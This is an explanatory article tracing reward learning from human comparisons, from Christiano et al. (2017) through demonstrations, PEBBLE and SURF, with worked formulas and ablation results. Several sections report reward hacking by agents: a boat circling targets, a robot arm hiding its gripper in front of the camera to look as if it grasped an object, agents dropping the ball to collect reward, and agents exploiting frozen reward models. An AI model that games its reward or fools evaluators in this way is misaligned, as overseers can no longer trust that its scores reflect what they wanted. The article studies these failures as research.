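# How reward models learned from human comparisons developed, from Christiano et al. (2017) to Preference Transformer and after

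## Learning a reward from comparisons: the basic ideas

A reward model is a neural network that gives each moment of a machine's behaviour a number, higher for better behaviour. People can train one without defining "better". They watch pairs of short clips and pick the better one, and a training program adjusts the network until its numbers predict their choices. A second program then learns by trial and error to behave in ways that get high numbers. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made this work for video games and simulated robots, and developers later used the same method to train chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers have since changed individual parts of the method, mostly because a choice between two clips reveals very little about which moments mattered.

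### Agents, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. For example, the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*, a standard test problem, simulates a two-legged robot in a two-dimensional world in steps of 8 milliseconds. At each step the agent receives the state, here 17 numbers for the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of the joints, and how fast all of these are changing. It responds with an action, here six numbers between −1 and 1 that set the torque at the six joints. The agent's policy, now usually a neural network, is the rule that turns states into actions.

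After each action the agent also receives a reward, a single number. In Walker2D a programmer wrote the rule for it by hand:

reward = 1 (for staying upright) + forward speed − 0.001 × (sum of the squared torques)

A robot that walks at 2 metres per second with every torque at 0.5 earns 1 + 2 − 0.0015, or just under 3, at each step. A robot that stands still earns about 1. The return is the sum of the rewards over a stretch of behaviour, so over a full run of 1,000 steps (eight seconds) the walking robot earns nearly 3,000 and the standing one about 1,000. Training gradually adjusts the policy towards actions that raise the return. Many algorithms also discount rewards, shrinking each one a little for every step of delay before it arrives.

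### Why hand-written rewards go wrong

That formula rewards staying up and moving forward, and a robot can do both by lurching or hopping instead of walking. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, demonstrated a similar problem on HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid. The researchers scripted one policy that hops while facing backward and another that rocks in place. Both earned about as much of the official reward for walking or crawling as the best policies the team had trained. Nine of the 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the official reward, and the only raters, two of the paper's authors, judged all nine unnatural.

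The same problem occurs in video games. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that played CoastRunners, a boat race in which players score by hitting targets along the course. The agent circled in a lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, but still outscored human players by 20% on average.

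The usual remedy is to watch what the agent does and adjust the formula. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) asked teams that had published self-driving work how they arrived at their rewards. All eight teams that answered had written a weighted sum and then tuned it by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably. Language models can now do the writing and tuning, and typically produce better rewards than people do, but these rewards still do not fully capture what people want. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a policy trained on machine-written rewards to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the official measure, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

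Someone who tunes a reward this way already judges behaviour by eye, then writes a formula to match that judgement. Learning the reward from comparisons removes the need to write the formula by hand.

### Comparing, scoring and demonstrating

People could also guide an agent by demonstrating the task, but that requires someone who can perform it. Few people could steer six joints by hand 125 times a second, and recognising a good stride is much easier. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, a survey by Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), gives the many joints and non-human bodies of simulated robots as a reason to ask for preferences instead of demonstrations.

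Scoring each clip, say from 0 to 100, gives more information than comparing two clips, because two scores also show which clip is better, but the scores can be less accurate. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. For each task, they randomly assigned 100 people either to give numbers or to pick the larger of two items, then converted the numbers into comparisons. For distances between cities, the converted answers were wrong 46% of the time and the direct comparisons 17%. For the areas of circles, the error rates were 18% and 6%. They were nearly equal for advertising taglines, at 31% and 29%, but taglines have no right answer, so "error" there means disagreement between people. Comparing also took less time in all seven tasks, though some of that saving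 may come from grouping the questions in pairs, which may have asked for fewer answers from the people comparing.

Shah and colleagues conclude that people do not compare two things by scoring each in their heads, because the converted scores would then have done about as well. They add that a comparison yields only a single bit, so comparisons give better estimates overall only where people make few enough mistakes in them. None of the seven tasks involved watching something move. Christiano and colleagues, who used clips of behaviour, found consistent comparisons much easier to get from people than consistent scores, especially for robots, but they report this as an observation, without error rates.

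### From a choice to a number

A trajectory segment is a short stretch of behaviour, recorded as states and actions and usually shown to people as a clip. Write σ¹ and σ² for two segments, and r̂(s, a) for the number that the reward model gives to action a in state s. Adding up r̂ over the steps of each segment gives two totals, R₁ and R₂. A preference model is the formula that turns these totals into a probability that a person prefers σ¹. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

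$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two segments' total rewards, much as the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the odds of a win. If the segments are equally long, adding 10 to the reward of every step doesn't change any prediction.

Suppose the totals are 3 and 2. Then e³ is about 20.1 and e² about 7.4, and the predicted probability that the person picks σ¹ is 20.1 / 27.5, or 0.73. The cross-entropy loss measures how badly this prediction fits the actual answer:

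$$\text{loss} = -\,\mu_1 \ln P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) \;-\; \mu_2 \ln P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)$$

Here μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0 if the person chose σ¹, the reverse if the person chose σ², and both are ½ for a tie. The loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31, if the person chose σ¹, and −ln 0.27, about 1.31, if the person chose σ². Training changes the network's weights to lower the sum of these losses over all the comparisons. With one comparison and nothing else to fit, training would keep pushing the totals apart indefinitely. Disagreement between judgements prevents this. If people favour σ¹ in 73% of repeated judgements, the loss is lowest when the totals differ by about 1.

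The agent then trains on the reward model's outputs as it would on a hand-written reward. In online training, it gathers new experience as it learns, and people can keep comparing clips of its latest behaviour. In offline training, it learns from a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour and cannot try new actions. In both cases the agent receives only a number for each step, not the comparisons, so which steps get the reward matters a good deal.

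### Which step earned the preference?

The loss barely constrains how a segment's total reward is divided among its steps. Suppose σ¹ has three steps, in which the robot pushes off, swings a leg and lands. One reward model gives these steps the rewards (3, 0, 0) and another gives them (1, 1, 1), so both totals are 3. If a person prefers σ¹ to a σ² with a total of 2, both models predict that preference with probability 0.73 and incur a loss of 0.31, so the label can't distinguish between them. But an agent trained on (3, 0, 0) would be rewarded only for pushing off, while one trained on (1, 1, 1) would be rewarded equally for all three steps. Working out which steps in a segment caused a person to prefer it is the problem of temporal credit assignment.

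More comparisons can help tell the two models apart. In a new segment, the robot might push off and then do two things that both models rate at zero. The segment's total is 3 under one model and 1 under the other, so against the same σ² they now predict 0.73 and 0.27, and the human's answer is evidence for one model over the other. The method needs many labelled comparisons to work out which steps deserve credit, because a single comparison pushes up the reward of every step in the preferred segment equally. A network tends to give similar steps similar rewards, so over many comparisons the steps that repeatedly appear in preferred segments end up with higher rewards. If two steps always occur together, no number of labels will separate their rewards.

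Two assumptions in the formula add to the problem, and later work challenges both. One is that the reward r̂(s, a) is Markovian: it depends only on the current state and action. A person may want the walker's legs to alternate, but Walker2D's 17 numbers describe a single instant and do not record which foot touched the ground last. Capturing that preference takes a non-Markovian reward, which also depends on what happened earlier. Christiano and colleagues mention this possibility in a footnote and suggest a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step.

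The formula also adds up the steps' rewards with equal weight. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge in another footnote that this could amount to assuming people are indifferent to when things happen within a segment. But someone who sees the robot fall over in the last half-second may well disregard the good strides before it. Preference Transformer, a system from 2023, therefore gives each step an importance weight, which sets how much that step counts in the judgement of its segment. This weight adds something new only if it depends on the rest of the segment, because a weight that depended on the current step alone could be part of that step's reward.

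### Learning from comparisons before 2017

Researchers were teaching agents by comparisons before deep networks made the approach useful. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) tried it on a robot in a maze and on two interacting robots. They had robot swarms in mind, where people know what the swarm should do but not what reward each robot should get for its part.

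A year later, the same three researchers reduced the number of questions the expert had to answer. In *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), the expert watches one whole trajectory at a time and judges whether it beats the best so far. The algorithm chooses each new trajectory based on how much the expert's answer is likely to help. About 15 judgements were enough on each of two small simulated problems, a car that must rock its way out of a valley and a course of cancer treatment. In both, a scripted labeller, a program that answers from a known measure of success, took the place of the expert.

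*A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, also from 2012, came closer to the later format by having an expert compare two short runs from the same starting state, often only ten steps long. The method inferred the expert's target policy directly instead of learning a reward. It assumed that the expert prefers whichever run is closer to what that policy would have done. On the car problem, 50 well-chosen comparisons worked as well as more than 500 random ones. On a swinging two-link robot, 25 random comparisons were enough, so there was little to gain from choosing them carefully. These tests were very favourable to the method, because the expert was again a program and answered by the same rule that the learner assumed.

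In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) allowed for human mistakes, which they assumed were more likely the closer two options were in value. Their method learned to balance a pole on a cart after two answers on average and a bicycle after about 15, and needed about 30 for a grid of 25 squares. They also found that simulated users made more mistakes when the algorithm underrated their competence. It then learned more slowly and kept showing them poor attempts that were hard to tell apart.

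These totals were low largely because of how the researchers described behaviour. For the pole they used nine features, one of them centred on the balanced position, so the algorithm only had to learn to give that feature a high weight. The 2012 method formed its own features by clustering the robot's sensor and motor readings and recording the share of time spent in each cluster, so Christiano and colleagues were not quite accurate when they later described the features in this line of work as hand-coded. But both systems valued a trajectory by a weighted sum of a modest list of features, an approach that was unlikely to work for a video game seen only as pixels.

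The credit assignment problem also arose in both papers. Akrour and colleagues noted in 2012 that an expert may dislike a trajectory because of some fragment of it, and proposed learning preferences over fragments as future work. By 2014 they were imagining a robot that could ask its user directly whether the problem was its dancing or its running.

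## Christiano et al. (2017): training agents on comparisons of short clips

Christiano and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI and DeepMind, replaced the short feature lists of earlier systems with a neural network that takes in the robot's state or the game's pixels directly. Such a network has thousands of weights, so fitting it takes hundreds or thousands of comparisons. The team limited the human time this required by asking people to compare clips of one to two seconds instead of whole trajectories. They gathered roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group, using less than ten times as much human time.

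### Three processes side by side

The method runs three processes at once. In the first, the policy acts in the simulator, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to collect more of the reward that the current reward model predicts. The second takes pairs of clips from the agent's latest behaviour and sends them to a person, who picks the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell". The program discards the "can't tell" pairs. The third refits the reward model to the person's answers and sends the updated model to the agent. No process waits for the others, so the agent keeps training on a slightly outdated reward while the person decides.

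At first the policy is random and the clips show a robot flailing. Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of their robot labels and 500 of their 5,500 Atari labels at this stage, so that the agent had some guidance from the beginning. They then asked for comparisons less and less often, at about half the initial rate by the time the agent had doubled its experience. For Atari, they also trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that comparisons of old behaviour would not outweigh comparisons of new behaviour.

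The agent's reward changes each time the reward model is refit. The team therefore chose policy gradient algorithms, which had worked with changing rewards in earlier research. These algorithms directly adjust the policy to favour actions that turned out well. The team used trust region policy optimization (TRPO) for the robots and advantage actor-critic (A2C, a variant of an algorithm called A3C) for Atari. They kept the usual settings for both, except for the bonus that encourages exploration in TRPO, which they adjusted.

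They also removed clues that could have revealed the task. In the standard robot tasks, a run ends when the robot falls, which can itself teach an agent something about falling. The team let runs continue and instead added a penalty for falling, which the agent had to learn about from comparisons. They covered the score in the Atari games with a black patch. They dropped the robots' penalty for large torques because people can't see torque in a clip.

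### Turning answers into a usable reward

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a person picks the worse clip shrinks towards zero as the gap between the two totals grows. Real people sometimes press the wrong key however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random. A follow-up by researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, writes out the correction. If P is the Bradley-Terry probability that the person prefers σ¹, the training program uses

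$$P_e = 0.9\,P + 0.1 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.9\,P + 0.05$$

because a random answer favours σ¹ half the time. P can't exceed 1, so the corrected probability can't exceed 0.95, and it can't fall below 0.05 either. For two clips with totals of 3 and 2, the prediction barely moves, from 0.73 to 0.71.

The correction matters when someone mislabels an easy pair. Suppose the totals differ by 10 and the person picks the worse clip by accident. The plain formula gives that answer a probability of about 0.00005 and a loss of 10, and reducing that loss during training would distort the reward model. With the correction, the loss is about 3 and small changes in the totals hardly affect it, so the mistake has little effect on training. The 10% figure was reasonable, because random answers are wrong half the time, which implies a 5% error rate on easy pairs, and Ibarz and colleagues later observed mistakes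 in 5% to 10% of their human labels.

The reward model is an ensemble of three networks, and the agent's reward is the average of their outputs. Each network trains on its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement, so their outputs tend to differ more where there are fewer labels.

The program rescales each network's outputs before averaging them and gives the final reward a mean of zero and a fixed spread. Comparisons don't determine the level of the rewards, but the learning algorithm is sensitive to their size. Matthew Rahtz spent eight months reproducing the system as a side project, and in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018) he describes losing a couple of months to a mistake in normalising the rewards and the pixels. His agents failed to learn even though the reward model predicted comparisons well.

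The program also uses the ensemble to choose which pairs people compare. It draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, has each network predict the winner of each pair, and shows people the pairs on which the predictions vary most. A pair ranks high if two networks favour the left clip and the third favours the right. A pair ranks low if all three rate the clips as equal, even though a person may find both pairs equally hard to judge. This method aims to collect labels where the networks lack data and to skip pairs that really are close.

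### Instructions to the labellers

Most of the labels came from contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. Each received a sentence or two about the task, and those labelling Atari clips first had to play the game for five minutes. The instructions asked them to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to consider only what they could see in the clips, not how the agent had got into its situation or how many lives it had left.

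These rules make people behave more as the formula assumes. A sum of rewards over a clip counts only what happens inside the clip, whereas a person without such rules might also care about the position the agent ends up in. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether such guidance works in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. People they trained to judge by summed reward followed that rule closely. Changing only the wording of the question also moved answers towards the intended rule, though the effect was statistically significant only in some settings. The formula may therefore have fit well in 2017 partly because of the instructions, and Christiano and colleagues did not try others.

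The instructions for the robot tasks were close to a reward function written in words. For the two-legged walker, contractors were to give priority to its centre moving to the right and use height to break ties. The instructions did not ask for a natural gait. For Reacher, an arm that should touch a target, they ranked a clip spent partly near the target and partly far from it below one spent at a middling distance throughout. A reward summed over moments can represent that rule only if the penalty grows faster than the distance. These experiments therefore tested whether people could convey a known goal through comparisons, not whether comparisons could uncover a goal that nobody had put into words.

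### Results on robots and Atari games

To measure success, Christiano and colleagues took tasks that already had a reward, hid it from the agent, and used it only to score the result. They compared training on human labels, on labels from a scripted labeller that always chose the clip with the higher true reward, and on the true reward itself.

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 labels came close to those trained on the true reward, though training was less stable. At three to five seconds per answer, 700 labels take between 35 minutes and an hour. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient. With 1,400 scripted labels, agents did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano et al. suggest that the learned reward may have been better "shaped", also rewarding steps that usually lead to success. If so, the agent got useful feedback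 sooner because the reward model could not identify exactly which step had earned the preference and gave some credit to the steps before it. They say the difference may instead come from the scale of the rewards or from the bonus for exploring.

Ant, a four-legged robot, did clearly better with human labels than with scripted ones. The contractors were told to prefer an upright robot above all, and staying upright proved a useful thing for the robot to learn first. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less effective. So the advantage came from a well-chosen instruction, and a script with the same priorities might have matched it.

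The seven Atari games were harder. On BeamRider and Pong, agents trained on 3,300 scripted labels did as well or nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. On Seaquest and Qbert they eventually came close but learned more slowly, and on Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a good deal without catching up. Agents trained on 5,500 human labels generally did as well as or slightly worse than those trained on the same number of scripted labels, and often about as well as those trained on 40% fewer scripted labels. Christiano et al. list human error, inconsistency between contractors and an uneven pace of labelling as possible reasons.

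In Qbert the player hops around a pyramid, changing the colour of its blocks. The agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, although scripted labels worked. Christiano et al. suspect that a clip of under two seconds is too confusing to judge in this game. The problem would then lie in the comparisons people were asked to make rather than in the network, because no reward model can recover what people want from their answers if they can't tell what is going on.

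In the racing game Enduro, by contrast, agents learned more from human labels than from scripted ones. The player scores by overtaking cars, which A3C almost never manages by random exploration. Scripted labels based only on the score therefore gave little guidance, and agents trained on them scored zero. Human labellers favoured any progress towards passing a car, which helped the agent improve gradually, and it outperformed A3C trained on the true reward. But the advantage depended partly on the algorithm. When Ibarz and colleagues replaced A3C with another standard algorithm, DQN, agents scored 1,600 with scripted labels alone.

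People do not always shape rewards well. In that follow-up, where agents also learned from demonstrations, those trained on human labels outperformed those trained on scripted labels only in BeamRider, and did clearly worse in Pong, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge. In Pong and Breakout, the labellers gave more credit for hitting the ball than for scoring. Agents could therefore earn reward by dropping the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit.

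The human-label results in the 2017 paper come from one run per task, while the scripted-label results are averages of five runs for the robots and three for Atari. Christiano and colleagues also report that one of them labelled the clips for Reacher and Cheetah because time was short, and that a contractor on Hopper strayed from the labelling schedule, which made progress on that task irregular. One run is weak evidence for this kind of training. When Rahtz reran a configuration that had worked on a very simple task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, it succeeded in one run out of three. The Enduro result is still believable because the gap was large and has a clear explanation, but small differences between human and scripted labels on the other games mean very little.

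### Backflips and other new behaviours

The method is meant for tasks that have no reward function, and the authors did the labelling for these themselves. Hopper, a one-legged robot, learned from 900 comparisons to do backflips in a row, landing upright each time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the training took less than an hour of a person's time, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The team also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. Their formula multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grew with height, power at the joints and backward motion. It worked, but the resulting backflip looked much less elegant than the one learned from comparisons.

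Half-Cheetah, a running robot, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. With about 1,300 comparisons, an Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, though changes in the background confused it. According to the project's code page, *learning from human preferences*, Rahtz reproduced the Enduro behaviour with human labels, so at least that result does not depend on the original team.

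None of these behaviours has a score. They were judged only from videos, by people who knew what they were looking for. A reward learned from videos can only reflect what the videos show. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its gripper between the object and the camera. It appeared to be holding the object, so the labellers approved. The team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

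### What happened when the team removed parts

Christiano and colleagues retrained their agents with one component missing at a time, using scripted labels. This kind of test is called an ablation.

On the robot tasks, agents trained on comparisons of single time steps did much worse than agents trained on the same number of comparisons of 1.5-second clips, which contain 15 to 60 steps. This is a little surprising, since a label on a single step leaves no doubt about which step it refers to. The extra behaviour in a clip evidently mattered more than the lost precision. The reward model learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. Longer clips also made better use of labellers' time, up to a point, because labellers needed a moment to understand any scene, and cutting clips below a second or two barely sped them up. The team chose roughly the shortest length at which labellers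 spent most of their time watching the clip rather than working out what it showed.

Another ablation replaced comparisons with exact scores. The scripted labeller reported the true total reward of each clip, and the network learned to predict that number. Although a score contains more information and these scores had no errors, comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks. The authors attributed this to the rewards' widely varying scale, which makes the exact numbers hard to fit. On Atari, where they had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither approach was consistently better. So comparisons are sometimes easier for a network to learn from, as well as easier for people to give.

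Choosing questions by disagreement did not reliably help, and on some tasks random questions worked better. The paper calls the method a crude approximation, since it finds pairs on which the networks' predictions are uncertain, and some of those pairs may be irrelevant to what the agent needs to learn. Christiano et al. would have preferred to estimate how useful each answer would be, as Akrour's group had done in 2012 on much smaller problems. Ibarz and colleagues found no benefit over random questions and dropped the ensemble because it slowed down the refitting.

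Researchers still use disagreement. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) calls it the most common way of choosing questions by uncertainty. Recent results with related methods are no more encouraging. In *LEMUR* (2026), Adikari, Peng and colleagues got only a modest gain on simulated control tasks from asking about the most uncertain pairs, and used random ones instead. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues studied language models of up to 7 billion parameters. They found almost no improvement in how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers, while each round of selecting and updating took 20 times as long. Their method ranked prompts by uncertainty and answer pairs by the gap in predicted reward, so it is not a direct test of ensembles. The method's main benefit was preventing occasional collapses in the weakest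 model.

### When the labels stop

In the most important ablation, Christiano et al. gathered all the labels at the start of training. Some Pong agents then learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. They repeated the same sequence of shots, apparently without end.

The early labels came from clips of an untrained agent, so they covered only the situations that such an agent gets into. Outside those situations, the reward model's output is a guess. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, explain that the guess is sometimes too high, and the agent then learns to seek out whatever earns it. Training therefore leads the agent towards the worst overestimates. When the reward model underrates a behaviour, the agent avoids it and may miss a good option. If labelling continues, a person soon sees clips of the overrated behaviour and marks it down, and the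 next refit removes the error.

A reward model could not safely work alone even when it had a full set of labels rather than only the early ones. Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from their successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. Although the new agents had a finished reward model from the first step, they did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than agents trained alongside a changing model. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse, and the predicted reward kept climbing while the game score collapsed. When labels were still coming in, the researchers saw such exploitation of the reward model only temporarily.

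McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found a possible reason. They trained Half-Cheetah agents with scripted labels, keeping the number of comparisons fixed but varying how long the agent practised between rounds of questions. More practice improved the original agent, but new agents trained from scratch on the frozen reward did worse. This may be because a skilled agent's clips nearly all show good running, so the reward model gets few examples of the awkward stages between falling over and running, which a beginner has to pass through. The data fit this hypothesis, since clips from the longest-practising agents clustered at high reward, while those from the least-practised agents covered the whole range.

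The same study found a reason to keep the ensemble. In a small two-room world, new agents trained on a single frozen reward network often did far worse than the original agent, and some earned almost nothing. When trained on the average of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original. Averaging flattens the accidental peaks in reward that a single network produces in places without labels. The ensemble made almost no difference to the original agent. Christiano and colleagues scored only the original agent in their ablations, so they could not have seen this benefit.

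Fresh labels reduce exploitation in language models too, but don't eliminate it. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of labelling, refitting and retraining, with a larger reward model standing in for the human labellers. The gap between predicted and true reward tended to shrink with each round, but some remained after the fourth in every variant they tried. Keeping the labels from every round worked best, which casts some doubt on the 2017 choice to discard all but the last 3,000, although the settings are very different.

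A learned reward becomes less reliable as the agent moves away from the behaviour that people have recently compared. A high predicted reward is not evidence that the agent is still close to that behaviour.

### Open questions

Christiano and colleagues acknowledged two simplifications in footnotes but did not test them. For Atari, the reward model used only the last four observations, about a quarter of a second of play. That is enough to show which way a ball is moving, but not what the player did earlier in the clip. They had suggested a recurrent network but did not build one, though Early and colleagues did in 2022.

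Christiano et al. mention discounting as an alternative to weighting every moment equally, with a rate either fixed or inferred from people's answers. But a discount depends only on a moment's position in the clip, so it could not give extra weight to a fall wherever it happened.

The paper's six authors also disagreed somewhat about whether the method needed fewer labels. An Atari run with 5,000 labels took about five hours of labeling, or $36 at the US minimum wage, and about $25 of computing. The paper's first version argued that, because these costs were so close, further savings in labels would bring diminishing returns. But Leike and colleagues, three of the six, wrote in the same month that people would have to review far fewer clips before the method could be useful in the real world. The $36 estimate applies only if anyone can judge the clips after five minutes of practice. If the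 judge had to be a surgeon or an engineer, labels would cost many times more for the same computing cost.

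## PEBBLE (2021) and related work: the same preference model with fewer human labels

Several groups tried to reduce the number of human labels needed by learning more from each one. They kept the same preference model, which applies the Bradley-Terry formula to a plain sum of rewards.

### Adding demonstrations in Atari

Ibarz and colleagues saw two reasons why the 2017 method needed so many comparisons. An agent that explores at random produces similar clips, so comparing them teaches it little. Comparisons are also slow, conveying a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time.

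They therefore added demonstrations. An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each of nine Atari games. The agent first learned to imitate these recordings, then trained on the reward model's outputs while keeping the recordings permanently in its memory. In one variant, the program also created labels automatically by pairing clips from the early agent with clips from the demonstrations and always marking the demonstration as better.

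Combining demonstrations with comparisons beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games and typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where points are rare, agents made no progress from comparisons alone. A single recorded episode was usually enough for a clear improvement. But demonstrations hurt performance in Enduro, where the trained agents easily outplayed the expert.

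This study also showed agents exploiting frozen reward models, and it gives some reasons why they could. A reward model trained on scripted labels usually tracked the game score well over 1,000 steps, a little more than a minute of play, but less closely over the 25 steps of a single clip. Agents can exploit a reward that comes slightly too early or too late, for instance by repeatedly approaching a success without completing it. Comparisons also don't record how much better one clip is. A labeller gives the same answer for 11 points against 10 as for 100 against 10, so the reward model learns the difference between 11 and 100 only if other pairs happen to link them.

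Human labellers introduced different errors. They favoured clips where the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, which created what the paper calls "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge they rated clips lower when the agent died, although the game's score ignores deaths, and the agent became passive.

### PEBBLE: exploring before anyone labels

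Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, wanted similar savings without demonstrations. Their agent spends its first 10,000 steps exploring on its own, before anyone answers a question. During this stage it earns a reward for novelty:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert$$

Here s⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th closest state to s among those the agent has already visited, so the agent earns more reward for reaching states unlike those it has seen. Maximising this reward approximately maximises the entropy of the visited states, a measure of how widely they are spread. By the time labelling starts, the clips show a range of more coherent movements instead of random flailing, so the first answers are more informative.

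After that, PEBBLE alternates between two steps. A labeller compares a batch of pairs and the program refits the reward model, an ensemble of three small networks. The agent then trains on the new reward until the next batch. To choose the pairs, the program draws a large random set and keeps those whose predicted preference is closest to 50:50.

### Why old rewards cause trouble

Christiano and colleagues used on-policy algorithms, which learn only from the current policy's behaviour and then discard that data. This makes them fairly robust to a changing reward, but they need a great deal of experience, and people have to supervise the agent throughout training. PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that stores every step in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it, so the agent can learn from each step many times.

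SAC relies on a Q-function, a network that estimates the return the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Training moves Q(s, a) towards a target:

$$r + \gamma V(s')$$

The first term is the reward stored with that step. In the second, γ is a discount factor of 0.99 and V(s′) is the value of the next state, estimated from the Q-function itself.

Suppose an early reward model gives 0.8 for leaning forward, and after more comparisons the refitted model gives 0.1. The buffer still contains thousands of steps marked 0.8, so the Q-function keeps overvaluing leaning. Because each target includes the value of the next state, the error also spreads backward to the movements that lead to leaning. New steps are marked 0.1, so the Q-function fits a mixture of old and new rewards that matches no version of the reward model, and training can become unstable.

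To keep the stored rewards current, PEBBLE relabels the buffer whenever the reward model changes, recalculating the reward for every stored step. This requires no new simulation or human answers, because the stored states and actions are still valid records of what happened.

The idea was not entirely new. Ibarz and colleagues stored no rewards in their replay buffer and calculated them with the current reward model each time they drew a batch, which has the same effect. Lee and colleagues applied the idea to robots, combined it with early exploration and measured how much it helped.

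### What PEBBLE achieved

Most of the tests used a scripted labeller that always preferred the segment with the higher true return. On three simulated robots (a running cheetah, a two-legged walker and a four-legged walker called Quadruped), PEBBLE with 1,400 labels did as well as SAC trained on the true reward. For comparison, the team rebuilt the 2017 method around PPO, a newer on-policy algorithm. With 1,400 or 2,100 labels, this version fell short of PPO trained on the true reward. Because each method was compared with its own algorithm trained on the true reward, PEBBLE's advantage does not come simply from SAC being stronger than PPO.

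The team also used Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated robot manipulation tasks such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward on all six tasks they tried, but it needed between 2,500 and 50,000 labels per task. That would take between three and 67 hours per task at 750 labels an hour, the rate Ibarz and colleagues assumed. The experiments used a scripted labeller that answers instantly, so they didn't require the human time that PEBBLE was meant to reduce.

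*Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) argues that earlier methods either ask more questions than a person could plausibly answer or restrict the reward model too much for realistic robot tasks. Its method, which learns across several tasks, cut the online feedback needed on Meta-World by a factor of 20. This reduction made it practical for the researchers to train robot policies with real users.

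PEBBLE's tests with people were much smaller. The researchers compared one-second clips themselves, for at most an hour per behaviour. Hopper learned to do a backflip from 50 comparisons, whereas Christiano et al. (2017) used 900. That saving looks very large, although nobody scored the backflips and each team judged its own videos. Quadruped learned to wave a front leg from 200 comparisons. In another test, a walker trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward got the maximum score while walking on one leg, whereas one trained on 200 human comparisons used both legs.

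PEBBLE tested each part of the method on Quadruped with 1,400 labels. Relabelling made a large difference, and early exploration improved the result further. Exploration also helped the PPO version on two of the three walking and running tasks, so its benefit does not depend on SAC. Choosing uncertain pairs helped on Quadruped and generally on the harder Meta-World tasks, but not on the simpler ones. These results are somewhat better than those for the same idea in 2017.

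PEBBLE became the usual starting point for later work, including Hindsight PRIOR, a 2024 system that changes how credit is divided among steps.

### SURF: labels that nobody gave

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) added two ways of getting extra training data for PEBBLE's reward model. The first, pseudo-labelling, takes uncompared pairs of segments from the replay buffer, and the reward model predicts which segment in each pair is preferred. If the predicted probability is above a threshold, 0.99 or 0.999 depending on the task, SURF uses the prediction as a label. The second, temporal cropping, cuts a shorter piece out of each segment in a labelled pair and keeps the original label. The two pieces have the same length but may start at different points in their segments.

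On Meta-World's Window Open task, SURF with 400 labels matched SAC trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE with 400 labels performed much worse. Park and colleagues estimate that SURF needs about one-sixth as many labels as PEBBLE, because the PEBBLE paper reports 2,500 for this task. But 2,500 was the smallest Meta-World budget in that paper, so PEBBLE might have succeeded with fewer. On the two-legged walker with 100 labels, each of SURF's two techniques helped on its own, and using both worked best.

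Four years earlier, Ibarz and colleagues had tried a different semi-supervised technique on Atari, but it helped little and made training less stable. They wondered whether Atari's images were the cause. SURF worked from images on simulated robots, so images alone can't be the explanation. The confidence threshold may be part of it, because results got worse when Park and colleagues lowered it to 0.95.

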